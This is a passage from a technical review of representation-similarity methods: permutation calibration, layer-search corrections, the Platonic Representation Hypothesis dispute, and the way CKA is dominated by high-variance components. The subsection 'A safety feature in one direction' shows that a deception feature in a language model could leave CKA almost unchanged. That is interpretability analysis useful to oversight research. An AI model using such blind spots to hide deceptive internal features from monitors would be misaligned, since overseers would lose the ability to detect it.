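Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on this layer-search effect. Suppose that chance scores have mean μ, and that the probability of exceeding the mean by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), roughly as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that at least one of M scores exceeds the mean by t is then at most M exp(−t²/2σ²). This expression falls below 1 only when t passes σ√(2 log M), and from there it shrinks quickly. The expected maximum is therefore at most about

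μ + σ√(2 log M)

The square root and the logarithm make the growth slow. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 is on average 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 1,024 is 3.2 above, and the best of 16,384 is 4.0 above. Neighboring layers of a real model resemble each other, so there are effectively fewer independent scores. The effect also matters more with fewer inputs. For debiased CKA, 3.2 standard deviations amount to 0.005 with 1,024 inputs, but to 0.05 with 100.

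Testing each pair of layers separately does not solve the problem, because about 51 of 1,024 unrelated pairs would pass at the 5% level. The usual Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below 0.00005 and therefore more than 20,000 shuffles.

A better method is to repeat the search for every shuffle. The researcher shuffles the inputs of one model, recomputes all 1,024 scores, and keeps only the highest. K shuffles give K maxima, from which the researcher computes the threshold, p-value and calibrated score as before. The observed maximum is then compared with maxima taken over the same number of scores. Statisticians have used this max-statistic correction since the 1990s.

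Every layer of the shuffled model must get the same shuffle. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, a common shuffle keeps the layers within each model matched to one another and breaks only the link between the models. Suppose we compare one layer of model A with 32 identical layers of model B. Under a common shuffle, the 32 scores are equal, so their maximum is an ordinary chance score, and the 5% threshold lies about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If each layer were shuffled separately, the maximum would be the best of 32 independent draws. The threshold would rise to about 2.9 standard deviations, and the test would miss real similarities.

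A drawback of the correction for ordinary CKA is that the layers with the highest chance baseline tend to set the threshold for the whole comparison, as Shi and colleagues point out. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.40 over a baseline of 0.05, and another scores 0.62 over a baseline of 0.55. The maximum is 0.62, the threshold is about 0.55, and the calibrated score is 0.16. On its own, the pair with the low baseline would have had a calibrated score of about 0.37.

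This can also reverse a comparison between small and large models. If the maximum rises from 0.62 in the small models to 0.66 in the large ones, while the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.61, the calibrated score falls from 0.16 to 0.13. Debiased CKA and mKNN largely avoid the problem because their baselines are the same for every pair of layers.

### Tests on synthetic data

Gröger and colleagues checked the procedure on data for which they knew the right answer. For single pairs of layers, they drew the two matrices independently from normal and heavy-tailed distributions, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. With 200 shuffles and α = 0.05, the false positive rate (Type I error) stayed at or below 5% in every configuration. When they added a shared signal to both matrices, the test's power (how often it detected the signal) rose quickly with the signal's strength. The test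 also tolerated more noise when the signal covered more directions.

To test the layer search, Gröger and colleagues built pairs of synthetic models with 2 to 128 layers each and filled every layer with independent noise, using eight dimensions per input. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, even though the layers were unrelated. The calibrated score stayed flat when they recomputed the maximum within each shuffle, but it rose with depth when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

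The false-positive result is better evidence that the code is correct than that the method is valid, because the ranking argument already guarantees a rate of at most 5%. That guarantee depends on an assumption about the inputs, which these tests satisfied by drawing every input independently.

### When the inputs come in groups

A permutation control assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two models are unrelated, pairing their inputs differently does not change the joint distribution of the data. Independently sampled prompts meet this condition, but paraphrases of one question, prompts made from one template and sentences from one document do not.

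Suppose that a thousand prompts consist of 50 templates with 20 fillings each. Two models ignore the fillings and assign each template a random 4,096-dimensional vector, independently of each other. With only 50 distinct inputs and so many dimensions, CKA is about 0.99 by chance. A free shuffle scatters the 20 copies of each vector among the other templates, and the average score drops to about 0.05. Compared with that baseline, the models appear almost perfectly similar, when all they share is that each treats the prompts from one template alike. Debiased CKA is also about 0.99, because it leaves out the comparison of each prompt with itself but not with its 19 copies. If the researcher instead shuffles the 50 templates as whole blocks, the shuffled scores are about 0.99 too, which shows that the original score is no higher than chance.

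Ecologists had the same problem with the Mantel test, which shuffles the rows and columns of one distance table before correlating it with another, just as a permutation test for RSA does. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map. When the smoothness was strongest, a test meant to give 5% false positives gave 25% to 40% with 50 sites, and up to 55% with 200. Nearby sites have similar values of both variables, so small distances appear in the same places in both tables even when the variables are unrelated. Shuffling one variable destroys its smoothness, so the shuffled correlations vary less than correlations between independent smooth variables do.

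Regressing geographic distance out of both tables barely helped, because a straight-line fit captures little of such a pattern. Covariate adjustment uses the same kind of regression, so it may have the same problem. The Mantel test worked when only one of the two variables was smooth, but this is of little use for comparing models, since both process the same grouped inputs.

The remedy is to allow only shuffles that preserve the grouping, since the choice of shuffle determines what a significant result means. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes how to do this with blocks of related observations. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to nested blocks, such as sentences within paragraphs within documents.

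| Shuffle | What it preserves | What a significant score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Free | each model's set of activations | any link between paired inputs |
| Whole blocks | similarity within each group | agreement about how the groups relate |
| Within blocks | the group of every input | agreement about differences inside groups |
| Circular shift | the order of a sequence | agreement tied to the exact position |

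You can permute whole blocks only if they have the same size and internal structure. You also need enough blocks to reach a small p-value. Five templates have only 120 orderings, so the p-value can't fall below 1/120, or about 0.008, however many prompts each template contains.

Winkler and colleagues analyzed brain scans of about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. With free shuffling, they found four significant links between height, weight or body mass index and the thickness or area of small regions of the cortex. None of the four remained significant when the shuffles were restricted to respect family ties. In simulations, the restricted shuffles kept false positives at 5% but slightly reduced power when the data were independent.

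The circular shift in the table is for inputs that form a sequence. Waehner and colleagues used it to compare models of electrical brain activity (EEG) with vision and language models, on recordings from six people who watched the same television series. Because consecutive moments resemble each other both in the brain and on the screen, the researchers slid one model's sequence along the other's by a fixed number of time windows and moved the windows that ran past the end to the start. They applied each shift to every layer and recomputed the maximum over layers. A sequence of n windows has only n − 1 such shifts, so they could run them all, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/n.

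In one family of EEG models, the raw mKNN with the vision model DINOv2 rose with model size, but the scores under circular shifts rose about as fast. Most of the apparent gain came from the larger models' greater sensitivity to slow changes over time. Under a free shuffle, that gain would have looked like shared content. Researchers who feed a model consecutive passages of one long text have reason to expect the same problem.

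### Two word counters that pass

A permutation control can't show why two models are similar, even when the inputs are independent, as the example of the word "kill" illustrated. A free shuffle breaks every link between paired inputs, so similarity due to shared length, topic, language or vocabulary counts as above chance.

A simple example uses two untrained models that only count words. Each has 1,000 dimensions, and each dimension is a weighted sum of the prompt's word counts, with random weights that differ between the models. Neither model can distinguish "The nurse warned the patient" from "The patient warned the nurse", because they contain the same words.

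When both models receive a thousand varied prompts whose word counts have an effective dimension of 50, the random weights distort the layout of the prompts only slightly. Debiased CKA is about 0.95, by the formula that Chun and colleagues derived for recordings of randomly chosen units. Shuffled scores of ordinary CKA average about 0.05, and none of 200 shuffles is likely to come near the observed score. The p-value is then 0.005, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles, and the calibrated score is about 0.95. If two large language models produced this result, it would look like strong evidence that they share an understanding of the prompts.

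One of Gröger and colleagues' tests seems to contradict this. They passed the same Gaussian noise through two unrelated random networks, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero at every width. But the result should depend on how many dimensions the noise has. For random linear networks with 1,000 dimensions, Chun and colleagues' formula gives a similarity of about 0.01 if the noise has 100,000 dimensions and about 0.91 if it has 100. Text and images are closer to the second case, because a few properties such as length and topic account for much of their variation. Cui and colleagues found a CKA of 0.99 between image networks with scrambled weights, which also suggests that the zero is specific to the noise in Gröger and colleagues' test.

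Restricting the shuffle partly solves this problem. If the researcher swaps long medical prompts only with other long medical prompts, agreement due to length and topic raises the shuffled scores as well as the observed one, so it is no longer mistaken for signal. This requires several prompts in each group, and differences in length or topic within a group still count as signal. The method doesn't work for vocabulary, because hardly any two prompts use the same words, and those that do are often near-copies of each other.

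## Do larger models converge? One dispute under four protocols

Baselines have already changed the answer to the well-known question of whether neural networks represent the world more alike as they grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that they do. Three later studies reexamined the claim with different baselines, measures and test sets, often on the same models, and each reached a different conclusion. Shi and colleagues then argued that the disagreement is largely due to the differences in protocol.

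### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption, for example, record the same scene. If one model trained only on images and another only on text arrange many scenes in the same way, the arrangement presumably comes from the scenes. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall.

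Huh and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized world of discrete events. Each learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together in time. At the optimum, the inner product of its activations for observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions. The two learners then have the same Gram matrix up to a constant, so CKA and mKNN are both 1. Real captions leave out much of what an image contains, and Huh and colleagues concede that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious image.

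"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect similarity to grow with scale. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

To test this, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia through vision and language models of increasing size. They averaged each caption's activations over its tokens, clipped values above the 95th percentile, and scaled every vector to length one. They then computed mKNN with k = 10 for all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. This score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text, but reached only 0.16. At that score, the two models share 1.6 of each input's 10 nearest neighbors on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. They left open whether this score reflects weak alignment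 or strong alignment obscured by noise.

The result depended on the choice of measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend". They considered CKA too strict because it also scores the similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They then restricted CKA to inputs that are neighbors in both models (CKNNA), and the trend became clearer as they lowered the number of neighbors. The choice of token also mattered, since the caption's last token, which Armstrong and colleagues use to find their directions, gave no strong sign of alignment. These choices may be sensible, but a trend that appears after making them is weaker evidence than one predicted in advance.

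### The Aristotelian reply

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs, made from 12 language models and 17 vision models. They calibrated each pair's highest score against shuffled pairings, repeating the layer search for every shuffle. They then correlated the scores with a ranking of the language models by capability.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
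|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only on local neighborhoods, meaning which inputs lie near each other. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The agreement does not extend to the distances between neighbors, since a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration. They call their hypothesis a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because two models with the same global geometry must have the same neighborhoods, but the reverse isn't true.

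The results support "little evidence of global convergence" better than "no global convergence". A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, so the capability scale has 12 points. The Procrustes result comes from 48 pairs that all involve one vision family, DINOv2. After calibration, every pair still scored above chance on global similarity, but most of the growth in similarity with capability disappeared.

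In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why networks' neighborhoods might agree when their distances don't. In their model, each input has a few attributes, and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute. Two inputs that share many attributes lie close together in every good network, but the exact distance between them depends on the weights, which vary with training.

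The effect of width has another explanation under the same model. Wider networks have room for attribute directions that are closer to perpendicular and so interfere less, which would make the networks more alike. Bangachev and colleagues found this pattern in 30 models when they extracted directions with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features. They therefore doubt that Gröger and colleagues' calculation for random matrices explains the width effect in real models. The calibrated scores don't rely on that calculation, though, because the shuffles use the real activations.

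### Neighbors in a larger test set

Among 1,024 inputs, the 10 nearest neighbors are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small set, both models may have the same nearest neighbor because nothing better is available. In a large set, the nearest neighbor can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same model of car for the language model, so the two no longer match even though both are reasonable.

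Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbors among a million pairs from Wikipedia, then among 15 million from a web collection. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 in the largest. When they instead set k to 1% of the test set's size, the score was stable. Similarly, with a million pairs, the trend with capability disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the set.

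A large test set doesn't lower every score this much, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Koepke and colleagues infer that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. On this reading, the neighborhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis are hardly local, because each covers 1% of a sparse set.

Shi and colleagues measured the same decline on nested sets of captioned photographs. The scores below are medians over vision-language pairs at k = 10.

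| | 256 images | 16,384 images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the set that counts as neighbors | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| mKNN | 0.091 | 0.0085 |
| Chance baseline, k/(n − 1) | 0.039 | 0.0006 |
| mKNN minus chance | 0.052 | 0.0079 |
| mKNN divided by chance | 2.3 | 14 |

The score falls by a factor of 11 but rises from about 2 to about 14 times chance. The highest possible ratio also rises, from 25.5 to 1,638, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that the models agree more closely. It shows that some agreement at close range is real, but the raw score shows how little there is, about one shared neighbor for every 12 images, whereas identical representations would agree at every scale. Koepke and colleagues similarly reject the ratio to chance as a measure of convergence.

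Shi and colleagues explain the decline by counting boundary crossings. An input's k nearest neighbors in one model lie within a boundary around it, and the overlap falls as the other model moves some of them outside and other inputs inside. Adding inputs while k stays fixed moves the boundary inward, so mKNN measures agreement at shorter distances. Scores with the same k/n should therefore be comparable, and the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 agreed to within 4%.

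The size of the decline still depends on the models. The fitted slopes imply that when the test set grows from 256 to 16,384 images, vision-language pairs keep about 9% of their score, pairs of vision models about 42%, and pairs of language models that differ only in their random seed about 96%. The larger test set makes mKNN a finer test, and pairs of an image model and a text model do much worse on it than pairs of the same kind.

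Another experiment bears on whether better models would close the gap. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models, old and new, with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the older models' trend partly continued. The vision models did not improve along with the language models, which could itself limit the alignment scores, although the plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2.

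Huh and colleagues found that longer captions raise alignment. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words, and alignment stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Even then, RSA between image and text models reached only 51–58% of its value between two vision models, while CKA reached 83–92%. Keeping only the three largest directions of variation in each model raised the RSA from 0.55 to 0.75, so the two kinds of model agree best on their coarsest structure.

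### Spanning trees and the role of distance

Gröger and colleagues' local measure, mKNN, ignores the size of distances, while their global measures use it. The contrast in their results could therefore come from comparing local with global structure or from how the measures treat distance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* separates these explanations with a global measure that also ignores the size of distances. For each model, it links all n inputs into the network with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the share of the n − 1 links that two models' trees have in common.

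In the example with four prompts, model A's tree first links prompts with the same intent, then joins the two groups with one link between prompts with the same wording. Model B's tree links prompts with the same wording first, then joins those groups by intent. The trees share two of their three links, so the score is 0.67, even though no prompt has the same nearest neighbor in both models. The score expected by chance for n inputs is 2/n, which is 0.5 here and 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

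On the 204 vision-language pairs, tree overlap generally rose with model size after calibration, just as mKNN did. The paper concludes that models converge globally as well as locally on which inputs are related, and that the weak point is distance. To test this, it multiplies each shared link or neighbor by

exp(−|log(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ)

after rescaling the lengths, where a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the calibrated mKNN scores average 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of their original level, and tree overlap falls almost identically. The growth with model size also flattens.

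The falling scores alone are weak evidence, because a stricter rule can only lower them. At τ = 0.01, a distance that differs by 10% gets almost no weight. If the absolute logarithm of the length ratio is exponentially distributed with mean b, the average weight is τ/(τ + b). With b = 0.16, this gives 86%, 38% and 6%, very close to the reported values. Distances to shared neighbors may therefore typically differ by only 15–20%. Whether that is a close match depends on how much distances vary within each model. The flattening trend is better evidence, and it held up in permutation tests across model families.

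Shi and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the claim of global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, because that is the shortest way to attach it to the rest. These links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two models shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly nearest-neighbor overlap, which helps explain why it ranked the 204 pairs almost exactly as mKNN did (a rank correlation of 0.968). Only the remaining links, which join separate clusters, can add global information. Models shared more of these than chance predicts in at least 93% of pairs, which is evidence of some global agreement. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number grows with model size, so spanning trees do not yet provide evidence of global convergence.

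### When calibration removes the trend

Shi and colleagues order all these measures by strength. If two models have the same distances between all inputs, they also rank those distances in the same order. If they rank the distances in the same order, they have the same nearest neighbors and the same spanning tree. Neither implication holds in reverse. The Platonic claim, in its idealized form, requires equal distances, but its evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbors, one of the weakest measures.

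Their Lattice Representation Hypothesis is that the set of tests two models pass describes what they share, and that studies disagree because they apply different tests. (A lattice is an ordering in which any two tests have a weakest test stronger than both and a strongest test weaker than both.) This general claim is closer to a framework than a prediction, and the testable part is the explanation of particular disagreements, especially the lost CKA trend.

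The earlier layer search example showed that calibration can reverse a comparison between small and large models. This can happen if the threshold, which follows the highest baseline among the layers, rises faster than the best score. Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The trend below is the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

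| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of size and the threshold by 0.0063, so the trend remained. In the other three families, the largest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. The trends of mKNN and debiased CKA, whose baselines are the same for every pair of layers, changed by 0.06 or less in all four families. Calibrated CKA also kept the direction of its trend when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network. Gröger and colleagues could therefore have lost the trend because they calibrated the maximum, so global convergence remains an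 open question.

Their evidence includes only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three sizes can be ordered in six ways, so even a perfect trend has a p-value of at least 1/6. Averaging over 17 vision models doesn't solve this, because all 17 are compared with the same three language models. The swing from 0.68 to −0.85 is good evidence of how much calibration can change a set of scores, but it provides little evidence about whether larger LLaMA models are more similar to vision models. Size, depth and width also grow together in these families, so the data can't separate their effects.

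Some predictions that Shi and colleagues recorded in advance failed. They expected calibration to weaken the Pythia trend, but it did not. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. The account of the threshold did better. They used the raw scores and thresholds forecast from each model alone to predict which of two Pythia comparisons would score higher after calibration. They could make a prediction in 352 of 357 cases, and all 352 predictions were correct.

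The two groups report different results even for debiased CKA, which should settle the matter because its baseline is zero at every layer. Shi and colleagues found that calibration barely changes its trend, while Gröger and colleagues' correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. With 1,024 inputs, chance scores of debiased CKA have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so even after a layer search the threshold should be around 0.01 or lower. Subtracting so little should hardly affect a correlation unless the scores are tiny. One group correlates scores with capability across families, and the other with size within a family. That could explain different starting values, but it doesn't obviously explain why calibration matters so much in one study and so little in the other.

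### Preprocessing can reverse the trend

Even the mKNN trend, which survived calibration in both studies, depends on how researchers prepare the activations. A few dimensions of a transformer's activations often have extreme values, which can dominate the distances between inputs. Huh and colleagues clipped such values before scaling each vector to length one. With the same preparation, Shi and colleagues found trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without clipping, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. A CKA trend of −1.00 means that the score against every vision model fell with each increase in BLOOMZ model size.

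This result covers one family at one depth, so it doesn't overturn the trend in general. But the change is larger than calibration caused in any of the four families, and a permutation null can't detect it because the shuffled activations were prepared the same way. No choice of preparation is neutral, since clipping discards part of what the model computes and keeping the extreme values lets a few dimensions determine the score. Bangachev and colleagues recommend subtracting each model's average activation and then normalizing, which consistently raised alignment in their tests, but a higher score doesn't by itself make this the right preparation. A convergence claim is more convincing if the trend survives several reasonable preparations.

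### What is still in dispute

All sides can accept that image and text models share some coarse structure, well beyond chance. Huh and colleagues' trend can be reproduced using the same inputs, preprocessing and model generation. The sides mainly disagree about whether global similarity grows with capability and whether agreement on 1% of a small test set should be called local.

Differences in how models stretch distances have so far failed to explain the conflicting results. If models agreed on the order of all distances and differed only in how they stretched them, neighbors would be preserved but CKA would be lower. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens in a small idealized setting when two learners use different training objectives. In real image networks, however, all 64 pairs trained with those objectives disagreed even on neighbors. In 136 vision-language pairs, allowing any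 order-preserving stretch explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch in distances, at the median, than a straight-line fit did. The models therefore disagree about which inputs are farther apart as well as about scale.

Agreement between models also wouldn't prove the philosophical part of the Platonic claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that models represent reality, because they could share a spurious correlation instead. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to examine how models use their representations in tasks. The more modest reading is that models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. Similarity between an image model and a text model could then come from the world, or from the habits of the people who choose and caption Wikipedia's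 photographs.

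## Why a few large components decide the score and small features vanish

A permutation null tests whether two models are related beyond chance, but not how much of each model the relation covers. CKA weights each direction of a representation by the square of its variance. One strong shared component can therefore bring the score close to 1 even if most other directions differ, and a weak feature hardly affects it. Adding more inputs doesn't change this, because the weighting is part of the formula.

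### Squared variances

Principal component analysis splits a representation into uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. Let λᵢ be the variance of the first model's i-th direction, and let uᵢ list the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length one. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second model. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA equals

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²)

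The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is the squared correlation between two directions across the inputs. With unlimited inputs, it is 1 for a direction that both models share and 0 for unrelated directions. A shared direction of variance λ therefore adds λ² to the numerator. A direction found in only one model adds nothing to the numerator, but its squared variance still enters the denominator.

Suppose two models share one component of variance 100, and each also has 50 directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other model. The shared component adds 10,000 to the numerator of CKA, and each model's squared variances sum to 10,050. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,050, or about 0.995, even though a third of each model's variance (50 out of 150) is unrelated to the other model. The effective dimension is 2.2, so the chance baseline with 1,024 inputs is about 0.002, and calibration would barely change the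 score.

A high score doesn't require a dominant component. If two models share ten directions of variance 1 and each also has a feature of variance 0.5 that the other lacks, CKA is 10/10.25, or about 0.98.

The weighting can also hide similarity. If the models in the first example instead share the 50 small directions and differ only in their large component, CKA is 50/10,050, or about 0.005. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result for noise. If one of two otherwise identical k-dimensional representations contains enough irrelevant noise, their CKA on n inputs falls to at most about √(k/n). For ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1, no higher than the chance baseline.

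With Procrustes distance, a direction's weight rises less steeply with its variance. Its cosine form, the normalized Bures similarity, sums variances without squaring them, so in these examples it equals the share of variance the models have in common. CCA ignores variance and weights every direction equally.

| What the models share | CKA | Normalized Bures | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large component, not the 50 small ones | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
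| Ten equal directions, not the weaker feature | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| The 50 small directions, not the large one | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Cloos, Li and colleagues checked this weighting on electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys (*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, 2024). They replaced one principal component at a time with noise of the same variance and compared the altered data with the original. As their proof predicts, the drop in CKA scaled with the square of the component's variance, and the drop in normalized Bures similarity scaled with the variance.

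Another experiment started from random numbers and adjusted them step by step to maximize their similarity to neural recordings. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder trained on the artificial data was less accurate at identifying which feature mattered than a decoder trained on the real recordings. Data optimized for Procrustes captured the low-variance components much earlier than data optimized for CKA. Optimization tends to raise a score in the easiest way available, so this experiment shows that CKA can be high when some task information is missing, but not that this is typical of trained networks.

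Some evidence suggests that a few components also dominate in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared layers within LLaMA-2 chat models and several other models. The rise and fall of CKA with depth closely followed the similarity of the top three principal components, but not that of the top ten.

### A safety feature in one direction

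A feature such as deception may occupy a single direction. If that direction accounts for a fraction p of the layer's variance, replacing it with noise lowers CKA by p² × PR, where PR is the layer's effective dimension. If the feature accounts for 1% of the variance, CKA drops by 0.005 when the effective dimension is 50 and by 0.0005 when it is 5. Normalized Bures similarity drops by 0.01 in both cases.

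A feature that is rarely active has even less variance. Suppose two models share 50 directions of variance 1, and only one of them has a deception feature, which shifts its activations by 3 units along a separate direction. If 1% of the prompts activate the feature, its variance is 9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.09, and CKA is 0.9999. A probe could still read the feature perfectly, because nothing else varies along that direction. If half the prompts activate it, its variance is 2.25 and CKA is 0.95. A balanced set of prompts makes the missing feature far more visible, but most readers would still interpret 0.95 as near-identity.

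The dominance of large components matters because variance can be a poor guide to importance, contrary to what Kornblith and colleagues' objection to CCA implies. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned two properties of its inputs, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, using the same kind of linear readout. Yet the linear property accounted for more than 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the nonlinear one for about 5%. In CKA's formula, a tenfold difference in variance becomes a hundredfold difference in weight.

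When Lampinen and colleagues compared models with RSA, a network trained on both properties looked very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute the same nonlinear property in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the underlying experiments, found that a feature's prevalence in the training data matters too. Deception is presumably neither simple nor common, so it could well be one of the features that account for little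 variance.

### Tests with a known answer

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, were the first to judge similarity measures by what probes can read from the representations. They took the last layer of the language model BERT and deleted its 768 principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each step, they trained a probe to tell positive from negative movie reviews. They considered a change detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

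| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA detected a change. PWCCA, the variant of CCA that gives less weight to minor directions, had the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to the random seed. By that measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model with a different seed. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first.

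Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes as a compromise, but its overall lead was small. Across all their language tests, the average rank correlation between representational distance and difference in performance was 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. In the hardest tests, which varied the seeds of both pretraining and fine-tuning, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that a single input can determine the score. They copy a representation and move one of its n points farther and farther away. If that point's original length is typical, CKA between the copy and the original approaches √PR/(n − 1), which is 0.007 for 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension (PR) of 50. The distant point creates a huge private component, as in the third row of the examples table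 above.

Davari and colleagues then retrained an image classifier to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs as similar as possible. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they maximized the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they minimized it. They also arranged the table of scores into pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the network with maximized similarity, some images from one class had moved far away from the others, although the training objective did not specify this. They note that such changes may not arise in many applications, and are more concerned about models whose training procedure is unknown, including downloaded ones.

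The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues is much broader, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in the models' accuracy or outputs. Three use groups of models that differ in how many of their training labels were random, in how reliably an artificial cue predicted the label, or in how much their training data had been altered. In these three tests, a good measure should give higher scores within a group than between groups. The last test checks whether a measure rates layers as less similar the farther apart they are.

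The table gives examples for BERT on movie reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 is perfect separation.

| Test | CKA, BERT | Best measure, BERT | CKA, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
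| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Artificial cue | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which compares nearest neighbors much as mKNN does. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Most of these tests change a model's training as a whole rather than one weak feature, so CKA's first place for language is consistent with the results on deleted components.

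The artificial cue comes closest to testing whether two models rely on the same feature. CKA separated the groups perfectly in ResNet18 but poorly in BERT, where the three best measures, all neighbor-based, reached only 0.64. These results come from one dataset and one way of reading BERT's activations, so they don't establish that language models are harder in general. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully control what each model learns, and they tested only last-layer representations.

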